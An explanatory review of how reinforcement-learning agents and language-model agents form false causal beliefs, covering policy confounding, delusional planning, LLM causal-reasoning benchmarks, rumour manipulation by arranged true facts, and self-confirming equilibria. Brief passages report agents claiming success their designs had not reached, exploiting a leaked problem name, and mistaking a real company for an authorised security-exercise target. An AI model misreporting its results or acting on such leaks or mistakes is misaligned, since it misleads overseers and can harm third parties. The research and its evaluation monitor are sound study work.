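Researchers have since studied something close to Skinner's procedure in the training of language models. To train a model on mathematics, developers often sample several answers to each question and make the answers with above-average reward more likely. Some models improve even when the rewards are random.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied this effect in OLMo-2, an open language model whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. They took one copy from the end of its general training and one from soon afterwards, when training had moved on to more selective and task-focused text. Both copies then learned from exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards. There were 16 runs for each combination:

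| Source of the stored answers | Copy that learned | Accuracy at start | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The answers and rewards were identical, so the difference between the two learners must come from the learners themselves. Mao and colleagues think the prompt calls up useful ways of working that the model already has, and that random rewards sometimes strengthen them. In a further experiment, they replaced the questions with random text. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% when they removed it.

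This account resembles Staddon and Simmelhag's, in which reward acts on behaviour that the situation has already prompted. Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes one proposal, which concerns a common limit on how much a single update can change each word's probability. The limit allows larger increases for words that are already likely, so training may amplify whatever the model already tended to write.

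In these experiments, correct reasoning did not cause the reward. The random reward happened to strengthen a useful habit, but it could strengthen a useless one in the same way. The gap between the average gains and those of the best runs also shows how much the results depended on luck.

### Correlations that the agent creates

In the examples so far, the reward did not depend on the action the agent repeated. An agent can also learn a false cause when the reward depends entirely on doing the right thing. The agent's own settled behaviour can create a spurious correlation in the data it learns from, which *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls policy confounding.

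The paper's main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but it can remember what it has seen. It must then travel right to the goal of the same colour, which gives a reward of +1, while the other goal gives −1. Each step gives −0.1, so a direct route is best.

At first, the agent needs that memory. Then it learns to go up at once after a green signal and down after a purple one, and to follow a separate path to each goal. From then on, its position reveals the signal. If green and purple are equally common, then for an agent on the upper path:

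P(signal was green | random movement) = 0.5

P(signal was green | settled policy) = 1

The remembered signal no longer adds any information, so a network can stop using it without losing reward. Further training consists almost entirely of these two paths, and neither reinforces the use of memory. The agent ends up going to the green goal because it is on the upper path.

Suau and colleagues tested trained agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes an agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent that remembered the signal could cross back to the correct side, but the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Every position and route the ice forced on them was also possible in the original maze, and agents that explore at random sometimes take such routes.

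The error also shows up in the rewards. Leaving out the cost of each step, the average reward for reaching the green goal is:

Under the settled policy: +1

Under do(position = green goal): 0.5 × (+1) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

Once its policy has settled, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, that goal is the right one half the time.

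Suau and colleagues describe the problem in terms of representations, meaning the part of its observations and memories that an agent uses. The signal and the position together are sufficient in the whole maze, because they predict the reward and the next position after any action, however the agent got there. Position alone is sufficient only under the settled policy, because it predicts correctly in every situation that this policy leads to but can fail in any other. They proved that the policy acts as a confounder whenever a representation sufficient under that policy leaves out something that a generally sufficient one needs.

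The order of events during training supports this explanation. With PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's experience, performance in the icy maze first rose and then fell as the agent committed to its routes, so the agent could cope with the ice at first and later lost the ability. DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, kept the ability when the store held 100,000 steps, but its performance declined when the store held 10,000. With the smaller store, DQN still coped if it continued to take random actions 10% of the time.

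The problem can also occur without memory loss. In another of their mazes, called Diversion, the agent can always see which row it is in. Its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore this information, and then fails when an obstacle forces it into the bottom row.

Policy confounding arises from the agent's own behavior, whereas other shortcuts are in the environment from the start. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added features that correlated with reward to a pole-balancing task, then replaced them with noise in testing. Similarly, the designers of CoinRun decided where the coin would be. A developer could find such shortcuts by inspecting the environment before training. The same inspection of the T-Maze would find nothing, because the agent creates the link between position and signal as it becomes good at the task.

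A policy's behaviour can also mislead a program that learns from recordings of it. In preference learning, the program infers a reward function from judgements about which recorded runs are better. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses a task in which the water around an agent ripples until the agent stops. If the recorded agent always moves straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. The learned reward function may then reward an agent for standing still anywhere. Random obstacles make this error less likely because they sometimes stop the recorded agent away from the goal.

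Suau and colleagues ran their experiments in small grid mazes and left open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which studies the advantage function as a possible remedy, lists five other studies that reported evidence of policy confounding.

### Planners that pursue impossible targets

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can learn a false cause as part of that model. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) tested this in a small task with two state variables, one of which correlated with the reward but had no influence on it. A model-free agent and a model-based agent both came to rely on that variable. The model-based agent's learned model of the reward also included the false dependency, and the agent used this model to generate simulated experience for further training. Both agents earned high rewards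 in familiar conditions. Under the largest change to the environment, both did badly, and the model-based agent failed catastrophically.

A learned model can also propose situations that cannot occur. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied planners in which one component, the generator, proposes future situations and another chooses which to aim for, in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They built a grid game in which the agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, while avoiding lava. Once the agent has picked up either item, it can't put it down.

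Some of the targets a generator produces can never occur, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are possible in the game, but the agent can't reach them from its present situation. For example, an agent that has both items cannot return to having neither. In one of the planners the researchers tested, about 3% of the generated targets were impossible and about 5% were out of reach.

A planner can favour a target it cannot reach if it ignores the probability of getting there. Many planners add the reward expected on the way to the value of being at the target, as if arrival were certain. Suppose fetching the shield is worth 0.7 and an imagined shortcut past the monster is worth 0.9. Such a planner chooses the shortcut. If it multiplied each value by the probability of arriving, the impossible shortcut would be worth 0.9 × 0 = 0.

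*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour delusional planning, and concludes that most planners of this type accept the targets they generate without checking whether they can reach them. Some estimate whether they can reach a target, but their estimates are often wrong because of the examples they learn from. A common training method takes situations the agent reached and treats them as if they had been its targets, so the agent gets many examples of targets it can reach and few or none of targets it can't. Like the greedy learner that never tries B, it lacks the experience that would correct the error.

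Zhao and colleagues added a separate evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach each target. If the agent never reaches a target, training keeps raising the estimate, so the planner can reject that target. Half of the evaluator's training targets came from the same run of the game, a quarter from other runs of the same task and a quarter from the generator, so the evaluator also learned about situations that the agent would never experience. In tests with two kinds of planner, it significantly reduced the number of plans with impossible targets and improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. The tests used small games in which the researchers could calculate exactly what was reachable, and the evaluator could not be checked this way in a less orderly environment.

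### Suspects

Any agent trained by reward is worth checking for five kinds of false cause. Suau and colleagues link all five to policy confounding, though the link is only a hypothesis for the last one.

- Timers. If every run begins in the same way and the agent always acts in the same way, the time tells it where it is. Earlier researchers found game-playing agents that relied on the on-screen timer or on background clouds. A short delay can be enough to break the connection.
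- Position. An agent's location can stand in for something it should remember, such as the signal in the T-Maze or whether it has already picked up a key. This fails when the agent arrives by another route or starts from a different place.
- Posture. A simulated robot that always moves in the same way passes through a narrow set of poses and may learn what to do only in those. Well-trained robots have failed when they started from poses that other policies had produced.
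- Past actions. In a game with no randomness, an agent can score highly by repeating a memorised sequence of moves without responding to the screen. One unexpected event puts the rest of the sequence out of step.
- Coincidences early in training. Agents that train heavily on their first experiences can have trouble improving later. The random policy that produced those experiences may have created correlations that the network then finds hard to unlearn.

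## False causes that language-model agents infer while working

A language-model agent can form a false causal belief while reading records, running tests or following a news feed. Its weights do not change, so the belief exists only in the text the agent has accumulated and is gone when a new session starts. But the agent still reasons the same way, so it can make the same mistake in the next session.

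### Causes read off a list of cases

Psychologists study such mistakes with the contingency judgment task. A participant reads about a series of patients, learns whether each one took a medicine and whether each one recovered, and then rates how well the medicine works. In a null contingency, recovery is equally common with and without the medicine. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give this example:

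| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

P(recovered | pill) = 40/100 = 0.4

P(recovered | no pill) = 40/100 = 0.4

The table gives no reason to think the pill does anything. People often believe such a pill has some effect anyway, because forty patients took it and got better.

Carro and colleagues generated 1,000 null contingencies, each with 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models to rate each treatment from 0 (not effective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective), and repeated every question ten times.

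| Model | Mean rating | Share of zero ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The models rated invented treatments, such as "Glimber medicine", slightly higher, if anything, than real drugs such as paracetamol. Prior knowledge might reasonably put a real drug above zero, but it probably doesn't explain the high ratings overall. The small samples hardly justify an average of 76 either. If 4 out of 10 patients recover in each group, the pill may still have a modest effect that the sample failed to show, but that possibility might justify a low rating at most.

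The experiment does not show how closely the models followed the data, because it included no medicines that worked. A model that rated every treatment 50 would look just as biased as one that had miscounted. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, and they did not ask the models to reason step by step before answering.

### Tests on a machine with a hidden rule

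An agent that can run its own tests does not have to rely on cases someone else recorded. The blicket task, which psychologists developed for young children, measures how well a learner finds causes by running tests. "Blicket" is a made-up word for an object that can make a particular machine light up. The learner puts objects on the machine, sees whether it lights up, and works out which objects are blickets. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together.

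In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned the task into a text game with two blickets among four or eight objects and a limit of 32 moves. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller open models. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and systematically worse with AND rules than with OR rules. AND rules are not harder in themselves, since a program that always chose the most informative next move solved every game of both kinds in a similar number of moves.

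Part of the problem was that GPT-4o chose poor tests. Each of the eight objects may or may not be a blicket, and the rule may be OR or AND, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. GPT-4o's tests left only one or two on average by the end of an OR game, but about 40 by the end of an AND game, compared with about 64 for random moves.

The models also drew wrong conclusions from good evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the record of the ideal program's tests, which leaves only one possible explanation. Scores on AND games improved, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. In one game, the machine lit only when objects 2 and 5 were on it together. GPT-4o wrote that object 2 had lit the machine by itself, which had never happened.

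DeepSeek-R1 made a subtler mistake in a game where the blickets were objects 5 and 7. Seven objects went onto the machine one after another, and the light came on when object 7 was added. The model reasoned that object 5 could not be a cause because it had been on the machine both before and after the light came on. But the same sequence would occur under an AND rule, where the light comes on only if both blickets are on the machine. Removing object 5 while leaving object 7 in place would have shown whether object 5 was also needed.

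GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment that psychologists had run with adults and four-year-olds. The participant first watches a machine that follows an AND rule, then sees new objects placed on it. Neither A nor B lights the machine alone, but A and C together do. Nobody tries C alone, so either C is enough or the machine needs both A and C. The children tended to conclude that A was a blicket too, consistent with the AND rule they had seen. Adults and most of the models tended to assume that C was enough.

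The researchers suggest that models absorbed this preference from text written by adults, but they did not test that explanation. They removed the preference by having a model first list many different hypotheses and then choose tests to eliminate them. The model then did as well with AND rules as with OR rules. The models could therefore handle AND rules, but initially gave them too little weight.

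The comparison with adults depends on who chooses the tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults run their own tests on a machine with four objects, and showed the records of those tests to 102 others. Under AND rules, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched. The researchers then let six models choose their own tests. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule:

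| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

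GPT-5 did better than the average adult on AND rules, and it needed about as many tests as adults did in the games it solved (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally did worse than the top human performers, but the researchers had selected those people for giving perfect answers. The other five models still did much worse with AND rules.

An agent does better still when it knows which rules are possible. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, 2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the start that the rule was either AND or OR, and the agent solved every game of both kinds. It did worse when the machine did something the instructions had not mentioned. In one version, the right pair of objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, and the agent answered correctly in about three quarters of games.

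In another version, the rule changed without warning after three successes. When the agent kept testing after the change, it found the new rule in 79 of 81 games if the rule was simple, but in only 80% of games if the rule required three objects together. In 12 of 110 games with the simple new rule, the agent stopped testing just as the change happened and reported a rule that no longer held. Its reasoning was not at fault in those games, because it had no evidence of the change.

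Models reason about causes much better when someone tells them the causal structure. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models short descriptions of two independent causes that could each produce the same effect. For example, either a fire or a faulty sensor can set off an alarm. Once the alarm has sounded, learning that the sensor is faulty should make a fire seem less likely. People adjust too little, by about 10 percentage points in the study's human data, while most models adjusted much more. Most models also avoided another common human error, letting the presence of one cause influence a judgement about the other before anything is known about the effect.

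But the models usually treated the causes in the description as the only ones, whereas people allowed for causes it didn't mention. This habit works better in puzzles than in investigations, where the real cause may not be listed.

### Seeing only the survivors

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 14 problems in which the agent cannot see an important cause. The agent designs a drone by deciding how much protection to give each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches but can inspect the damage only on drones that survive. It then submits a final design with a report explaining why the design should work, and the simulator flies 1,000 drones of that design.

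In a family of problems called Antenna Trap, a drone's working antenna sends out signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather breaks some antennas, and the drones that lose theirs are more likely to survive. Most survivors therefore have broken antennas, and an agent may conclude that the antenna needs more protection.

Some invented numbers show why this is a mistake. Suppose the weather breaks half of all antennas, and that 80% of drones with a broken antenna survive, compared with 40% of the others. Out of 100 drones, 40 survive with a broken antenna and 20 with a working one, so two thirds of the survivors have antenna damage. Now suppose that a stronger antenna breaks only 10% of the time:

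P(survive | do(standard antenna)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

P(survive | do(strong antenna)) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

The agent also learns how many drones in each batch survived, so it could discover the mistake by comparing the two designs. But batches of 20 are too small to reliably show a difference of 16 points, so the agent would have to use much of its budget on this one question.

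In the other family of problems, the confounder is electromagnetic interference, which the agent cannot see. It determines both how high the drones fly and how many of them fail.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78 to 85%. The unchanged starting design scored 49.0% and random designs scored 52.0%, so the better agents had learned something useful. When Chen and colleagues replaced the survivors' records with a balanced sample, the agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, which shows that the biased records caused much of the shortfall.

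The agents' explanations were much worse than their designs. Three language models graded the reports, and 87 to 92% of sessions scored zero on each criterion for causal reasoning. The graders agreed only moderately on these criteria, but some of the designs also suggest poor causal reasoning. In about 10% of 504 Antenna Trap sessions, the agent tried the correct, low level of antenna protection and then submitted a design with at least twice as much. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent saw 70% of its drones survive with antenna protection at 5, but submitted a design with it at 10.

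Among agents whose trial designs had survival rates of 75 to 85%, Chen and colleagues found that those that had correctly identified the mechanism did 3.0 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse. A high score in a small batch is partly luck, and an agent that does not know why its design works cannot easily tell how much of the score is due to the design.

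Agents also declared success in 39 sessions where their designs fell clearly short of the target. Before seeing its result, GLM-4.7 said it expected to exceed the required 75%, but its design reached only 50.1%.

In early runs, a software leak let agents read the name of the problem they were working on. The survival rate in those runs averaged 18.5 points higher than in runs after the researchers removed the name. One agent worked out from the name alone that conditions would change before the final test. Agents could apparently act on the right idea once they had it, but they rarely inferred it from the data.

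### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

In CausalGame, a false belief usually led to a worse design, but a false belief can be harder to notice when the agent's solution works. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) has agents investigate invented organisms, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can run 31 experiments, enough to test every gene. It must name the fault before it tries a repair, so it cannot base its diagnosis on which repair works.

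| Model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |

These scores come from 20 organisms per model, so small differences between models mean little. Doing nothing scores 15% for repair because in a few organisms the trait is so close to its healthy range that random variation can move it back into that range.

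A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis. Suppose gene A switches on gene B, and B raises a trait. The trait is too high, perhaps because one of the genes is stuck on, and blocking a gene overrides its fault. Blocking B lowers the trait whichever gene is stuck, so it is a good repair but doesn't reveal the cause. Blocking A lowers the trait only if A is stuck, so the result shows which gene is at fault.

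Gogleva and colleagues used 420 sessions on 60 organisms to study where diagnoses went wrong. Running too few experiments did not explain the errors, since models were correct 26% of the time when they ran more experiments than was usual for them and 29% of the time when they ran fewer. A lack of available evidence did not explain the errors either, since the permitted experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms.

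The agents chose their experiments poorly. For organisms with a rival explanation that experiments could rule out, only 24.1% of the agents' experiments could help rule it out, compared with 19.2% if they had chosen at random. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures a related confirmation bias in rule discovery, where models favour tests that fit their current hypothesis.

Even so, 91% of the sessions on these organisms included at least one experiment that distinguished the true fault from a rival, usually with many experiments still to come. The final diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, three experiments in a row contradicted the idea that a gene called G008 was at fault. The agent ran 14 more experiments, still blamed G008 and then repaired the organism.

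To locate the failure more exactly, the researchers stopped recorded sessions just before the diagnosis and asked all seven models about the evidence. They varied how much help the models received:

| What the model received | Range of accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| One decisive experiment, two possible causes and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible causes and what each predicts | 88–100% |
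| The full record and two possible causes | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record and interpret it correctly. Their accuracy fell when they had to work out for themselves what each of the two possible causes predicted, and the weakest model did no better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The hypothesis-driven exploration that Lange and Kording describe depends on working out these predictions, because without them an agent cannot choose an experiment that separates two explanations or learn from its result.

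The models were also poor at recognising uninformative results. When the two causes predicted almost the same measurement, the models correctly said in only 30 to 53% of cases that the result could not distinguish between them. They usually chose the cause whose prediction was closer to the result, even though the difference was smaller than the measurement noise.

In the records, agents that had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down identified it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had pushed it in only one direction. Agents that had never tested it were always wrong. This does not prove that testing in both directions causes better diagnoses, because an agent that already suspects the right gene may test it more thoroughly. Still, someone reading an agent's log can quickly check for tests in both directions, and their absence is a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

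### Conclusions that someone else arranged

Someone can deliberately lead an agent to a false conclusion using only true statements, as Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They had GPT-4.1-mini select facts from real Twitter reports about six news events, arrange them into a series of posts that suggested a particular rumour, and check each post against its source. The posts never presented the rumour as an established fact. Other models then read the posts, described what had happened, said how sure they were, and finally judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

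The posts about the Sydney café siege mentioned hostages visible through the windows and a count of 13 people, and the agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. The posts about the unrest in Ferguson reported that police had released surveillance footage and that media coverage had turned to the character of Michael Brown, the man police had shot. The agent concluded that the police were leading a smear campaign.

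About three quarters of the rumours in one sample concerned single facts, such as a number or someone's identity, so the experiment does not directly test causal beliefs. But the Ferguson agent did attribute a sequence of events to a hidden intention, which is a causal claim. If someone placed reports of a software update and a fault side by side, the same error could make an agent believe that the update caused the fault. Hu and colleagues compare their results with the case of a Claude agent that mistook a real company for part of an authorised security exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's.

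The researchers tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours, and 12 accepted them more than 65% of the time. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so an agent that accepted one believed it without enough evidence but was not always wrong. The agents were also often confident. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the agent gave its own account with a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs.

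The arrangement of the facts strongly affected whether agents accepted rumours. In one of the six events, agents accepted 77.0% of rumours when the posts had gone through the full process of selection, ordering and revision, but only 26.8% when a single prompt had produced them. Asking agents to reason step by step did not make them less likely to accept rumours, and it made the two small models tested more likely to accept them.

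Second opinions helped little. When five agents voted, the majority still accepted 60 to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate model that read the original posts and all five reports accepted 58 to 70%. Every agent had read the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

Hu and colleagues also examined which posts had the most influence. Removing the post that most increased belief on its own reversed the agent's verdict in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. However, narratives with valid evidence produced similar patterns of influence, so an influential post is not necessarily misleading. The researchers therefore built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. If the posts strongly suggest the claim but none establishes it, the monitor warns the agent, which may then answer "uncertain".

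The monitor improved accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models, but much of the gain may come from the models becoming more cautious in general. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as a correct response to a rumour. An agent that accepted no claims would therefore have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models scored 68 to 77% on versions of the test with fictional names and lower on the original versions. The monitor also checks posts one at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when several posts together establish a conclusion.

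### Whether newer models do better

Most of the models in these studies were released between 2024 and the first half of 2026, and none belongs to the generation in use at the end of 2026. The models that rated ineffective medicines were all released in 2024.

Newer models have improved on the blicket task. Models from early 2025 systematically struggled with AND rules, but GPT-5 found nearly all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found all of them when it knew the possible rules. These games are small, with at most five objects in the later studies, so a capable model can keep track of every possibility.

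The longer investigations show no such steady improvement. In CausalGame, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the newer Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 did no better with more reasoning, averaging 66.8% at its standard setting and 65.4% at its highest. In the organism experiments, GPT-5.1 made fewer correct diagnoses than the older GPT-4.1, although the difference is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the seven models but named the wrong fault in nearly half of the organisms it repaired.

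The rates for arranged evidence are the hardest to apply to current agents. The newest model in that study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Ten of the 14 models were either open models with at most 14 billion parameters or 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5.

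## When further experience corrects a false model and when it does not

Some false causal models do not survive their first use. Halpern and colleagues contrast the governor who paid for dead cobras with the tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn. Each acted on a false model and chose the best action according to it, but only the governor found out:

| Action | What the false model predicts | What really happens | Does the agent do it? |
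|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the bounty | Fewer snakes | More snakes | Yes |
| Pay no bounty | The usual number | The usual number | No |
| Perform the ritual | Sunrise | Sunrise | Yes |
| Skip the ritual | No sunrise | Sunrise | No |

An investigator can make the same table for a suspected false belief in an AI agent. Ordinary operation will probably expose the error if the false model wrongly predicts the result of the action the agent prefers, but it will not if the model is wrong only about actions the agent avoids.

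An agent may try every action and still not reach the truth, because the truth is not among the hypotheses it can consider. More exploration may do little for such an agent, though it usually helps one that has been avoiding the action that would reveal its error.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists call the tribe's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. For a single agent, it has two conditions:

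- The agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs.
- Its beliefs correctly predict the results of that action.

An agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take may be false. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains that people learn passively from what they do, but cannot learn the consequences of things they don't do. A greedy learner that never retries an action is stuck in the same way. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2019), in *Causality and deceit*, proved that self-confirming causal models always exist under very mild assumptions, but the proof does not show how often agents will adopt them.

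Rational agents sometimes experiment, which should remove some of these beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which ones would remain. They use "superstition" for any objectively false belief, not just for habits like those of Skinner's pigeons. Their example is a law from the Code of Hammurabi that required a person accused of a crime to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house, but if they survived, the accuser was put to death. The law seems to assume that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

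Fudenberg and Levine ask why the lawgivers did not just announce that lightning would strike criminals, which would have needed no judges or witnesses. They answer that young people would have tested the claim. For a patient person, it is worth committing a few crimes while young to find out whether crime is punished, because someone who learns that it isn't can profit from crime for a lifetime. Most would discover that lightning strikes the guilty and the innocent equally often.

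The belief about the river is harder to test. Suppose that anyone who leaps in drowns with probability 0.5, guilty or not. Death costs 10, a crime brings the criminal 2, and a false accusation brings the accuser 2. An accuser who believes that the innocent never drown expects certain death for lying:

Value of a true accusation: 0.5 × (−10) = −5

Value of a false accusation, as the accuser sees it: 2 − 10 = −8

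Real value of a false accusation: 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3

The accuser tells the truth, although lying would give a higher payoff. Crime is worth 2 − 5 = −3 to a criminal whom the accuser names, so young criminals soon learn to stop. But accusers act only after a crime, and crimes are now rare. An accuser who tried a false accusation would seldom have a chance to use what they learned, so trying one is not worth the apparent risk.

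*Superstition and Rational Learning* concludes that false beliefs generally last longer when they concern events two or more steps away from normal behaviour. People also try things by accident, so experience may eventually correct even these beliefs.

The same reasoning suggests that an AI agent's false beliefs are likely to last when they concern situations it rarely encounters. For example, an agent that keeps a machine cool rarely sees it overheat, so it may hold a false belief about the emergency valve for years. Even an agent that explores sensibly has little reason to test the valve, because it would rarely use what it learned.

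### An ideal agent that never explores

An agent may also avoid the action that would show its model is false because it expects that action to cause a disaster. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this can happen even to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI starts by giving some probability to every computable environment, so its hypotheses include the true environment if that environment is computable. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward.

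The result depends on the starting probabilities, which statisticians call the prior. Leike and Hutter take any routine that a computer could follow and construct a "dogmatic prior" that keeps AIXI to it. They begin with an ordinary prior and add a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as long as the agent keeps to the routine. If the agent ever departs from it, this hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". They give the hell hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. While the agent follows the routine, its beliefs are:

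P(hell awaits any departure) = 1/(1 + ε)

P(the ordinary prior is right) = ε/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, these are about 99% and 1%. They never change, because both models predict the same observations for an agent that keeps to the routine.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects a departure from the routine to bring at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. It keeps to the routine as long as it expects the routine to bring an average reward above 0.01, even if something else would bring the maximum of 1. Like the agent in the machine room, which also gave the truth a probability of only 1% at first, the dogmatic agent could recover if it ever ran the experiment.

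Leike and Hutter deliberately chose a harmful prior, so their proof does not show that trained agents have a similar one. It does show that ideal reasoning and unlimited experience do not guarantee that an agent will correct a false model. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof that pairs each possible environment with a twin that punishes departures from a given policy.

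Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate drive to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that assigns a 1% probability to departures being safe would then sometimes depart.

Exploration is a poor way to correct a belief when the feared disaster may be real. An agent that believes a certain command will wipe a production database should not run the command to find out. It needs other evidence, such as the result of running the command on a test copy of the database or a record of what happened when someone else ran it.

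### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) gives the example of an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and the instructor's comments have no effect. A student who performs poorly will usually do better next time because the first performance was unusually bad, and one who performs well will usually do worse.

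The instructor assumes that any average change must come from the praise or the criticism. The instructor mostly criticises poor performances and praises good ones, so improvement tends to follow criticism and decline tends to follow praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and may begin to criticise even fairly good performances.

This instructor's error comes from combining a wrong assumption with choosing praise or criticism according to performance. It does not come from avoiding either one, since the instructor uses both all the time. If the instructor chose by tossing a coin, the average change in performance would be zero after both, and the instructor would infer no effect from either, even with the wrong model. The false effect would reappear in new data as soon as the instructor went back to choosing by performance.

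Esponda and Pouzo call the stable outcome of such learning a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent's beliefs settle on the hypotheses that best fit the data its own actions produce, and its actions are optimal given those beliefs. A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the truth is among the agent's hypotheses but its data do not rule out all the others.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to AI. Let Q(y | a) be the true probability of result y after action a, and let Qθ(y | a) be the probability according to hypothesis θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly the hypothesis fits:

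D(a, θ) = Σ Q(y | a) × ln[Q(y | a) / Qθ(y | a)], summed over all results y

It is zero when the hypothesis gives exactly the right probabilities. The model is misspecified if, for some action, even the best hypothesis has a divergence above zero. If the agent takes action a with frequency π(a), its beliefs settle on:

θ* = the θ that makes Σ π(a) × D(a, θ) smallest, summed over all actions a

An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if an agent that always takes it arrives at beliefs under which that action is best. A hypothesis's fit depends on the agent's behaviour because errors about each action are weighted by how often the agent takes it, π(a). A hypothesis can therefore be badly wrong about a rare action with little effect on its overall fit.

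Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that can choose right or left, each of which pays off half the time. The agent wrongly assumes that one option pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. When it chooses right, it wins half the time, which suggests that left is better. It then switches to left, again wins half the time, and concludes that right is better, so it keeps switching forever.

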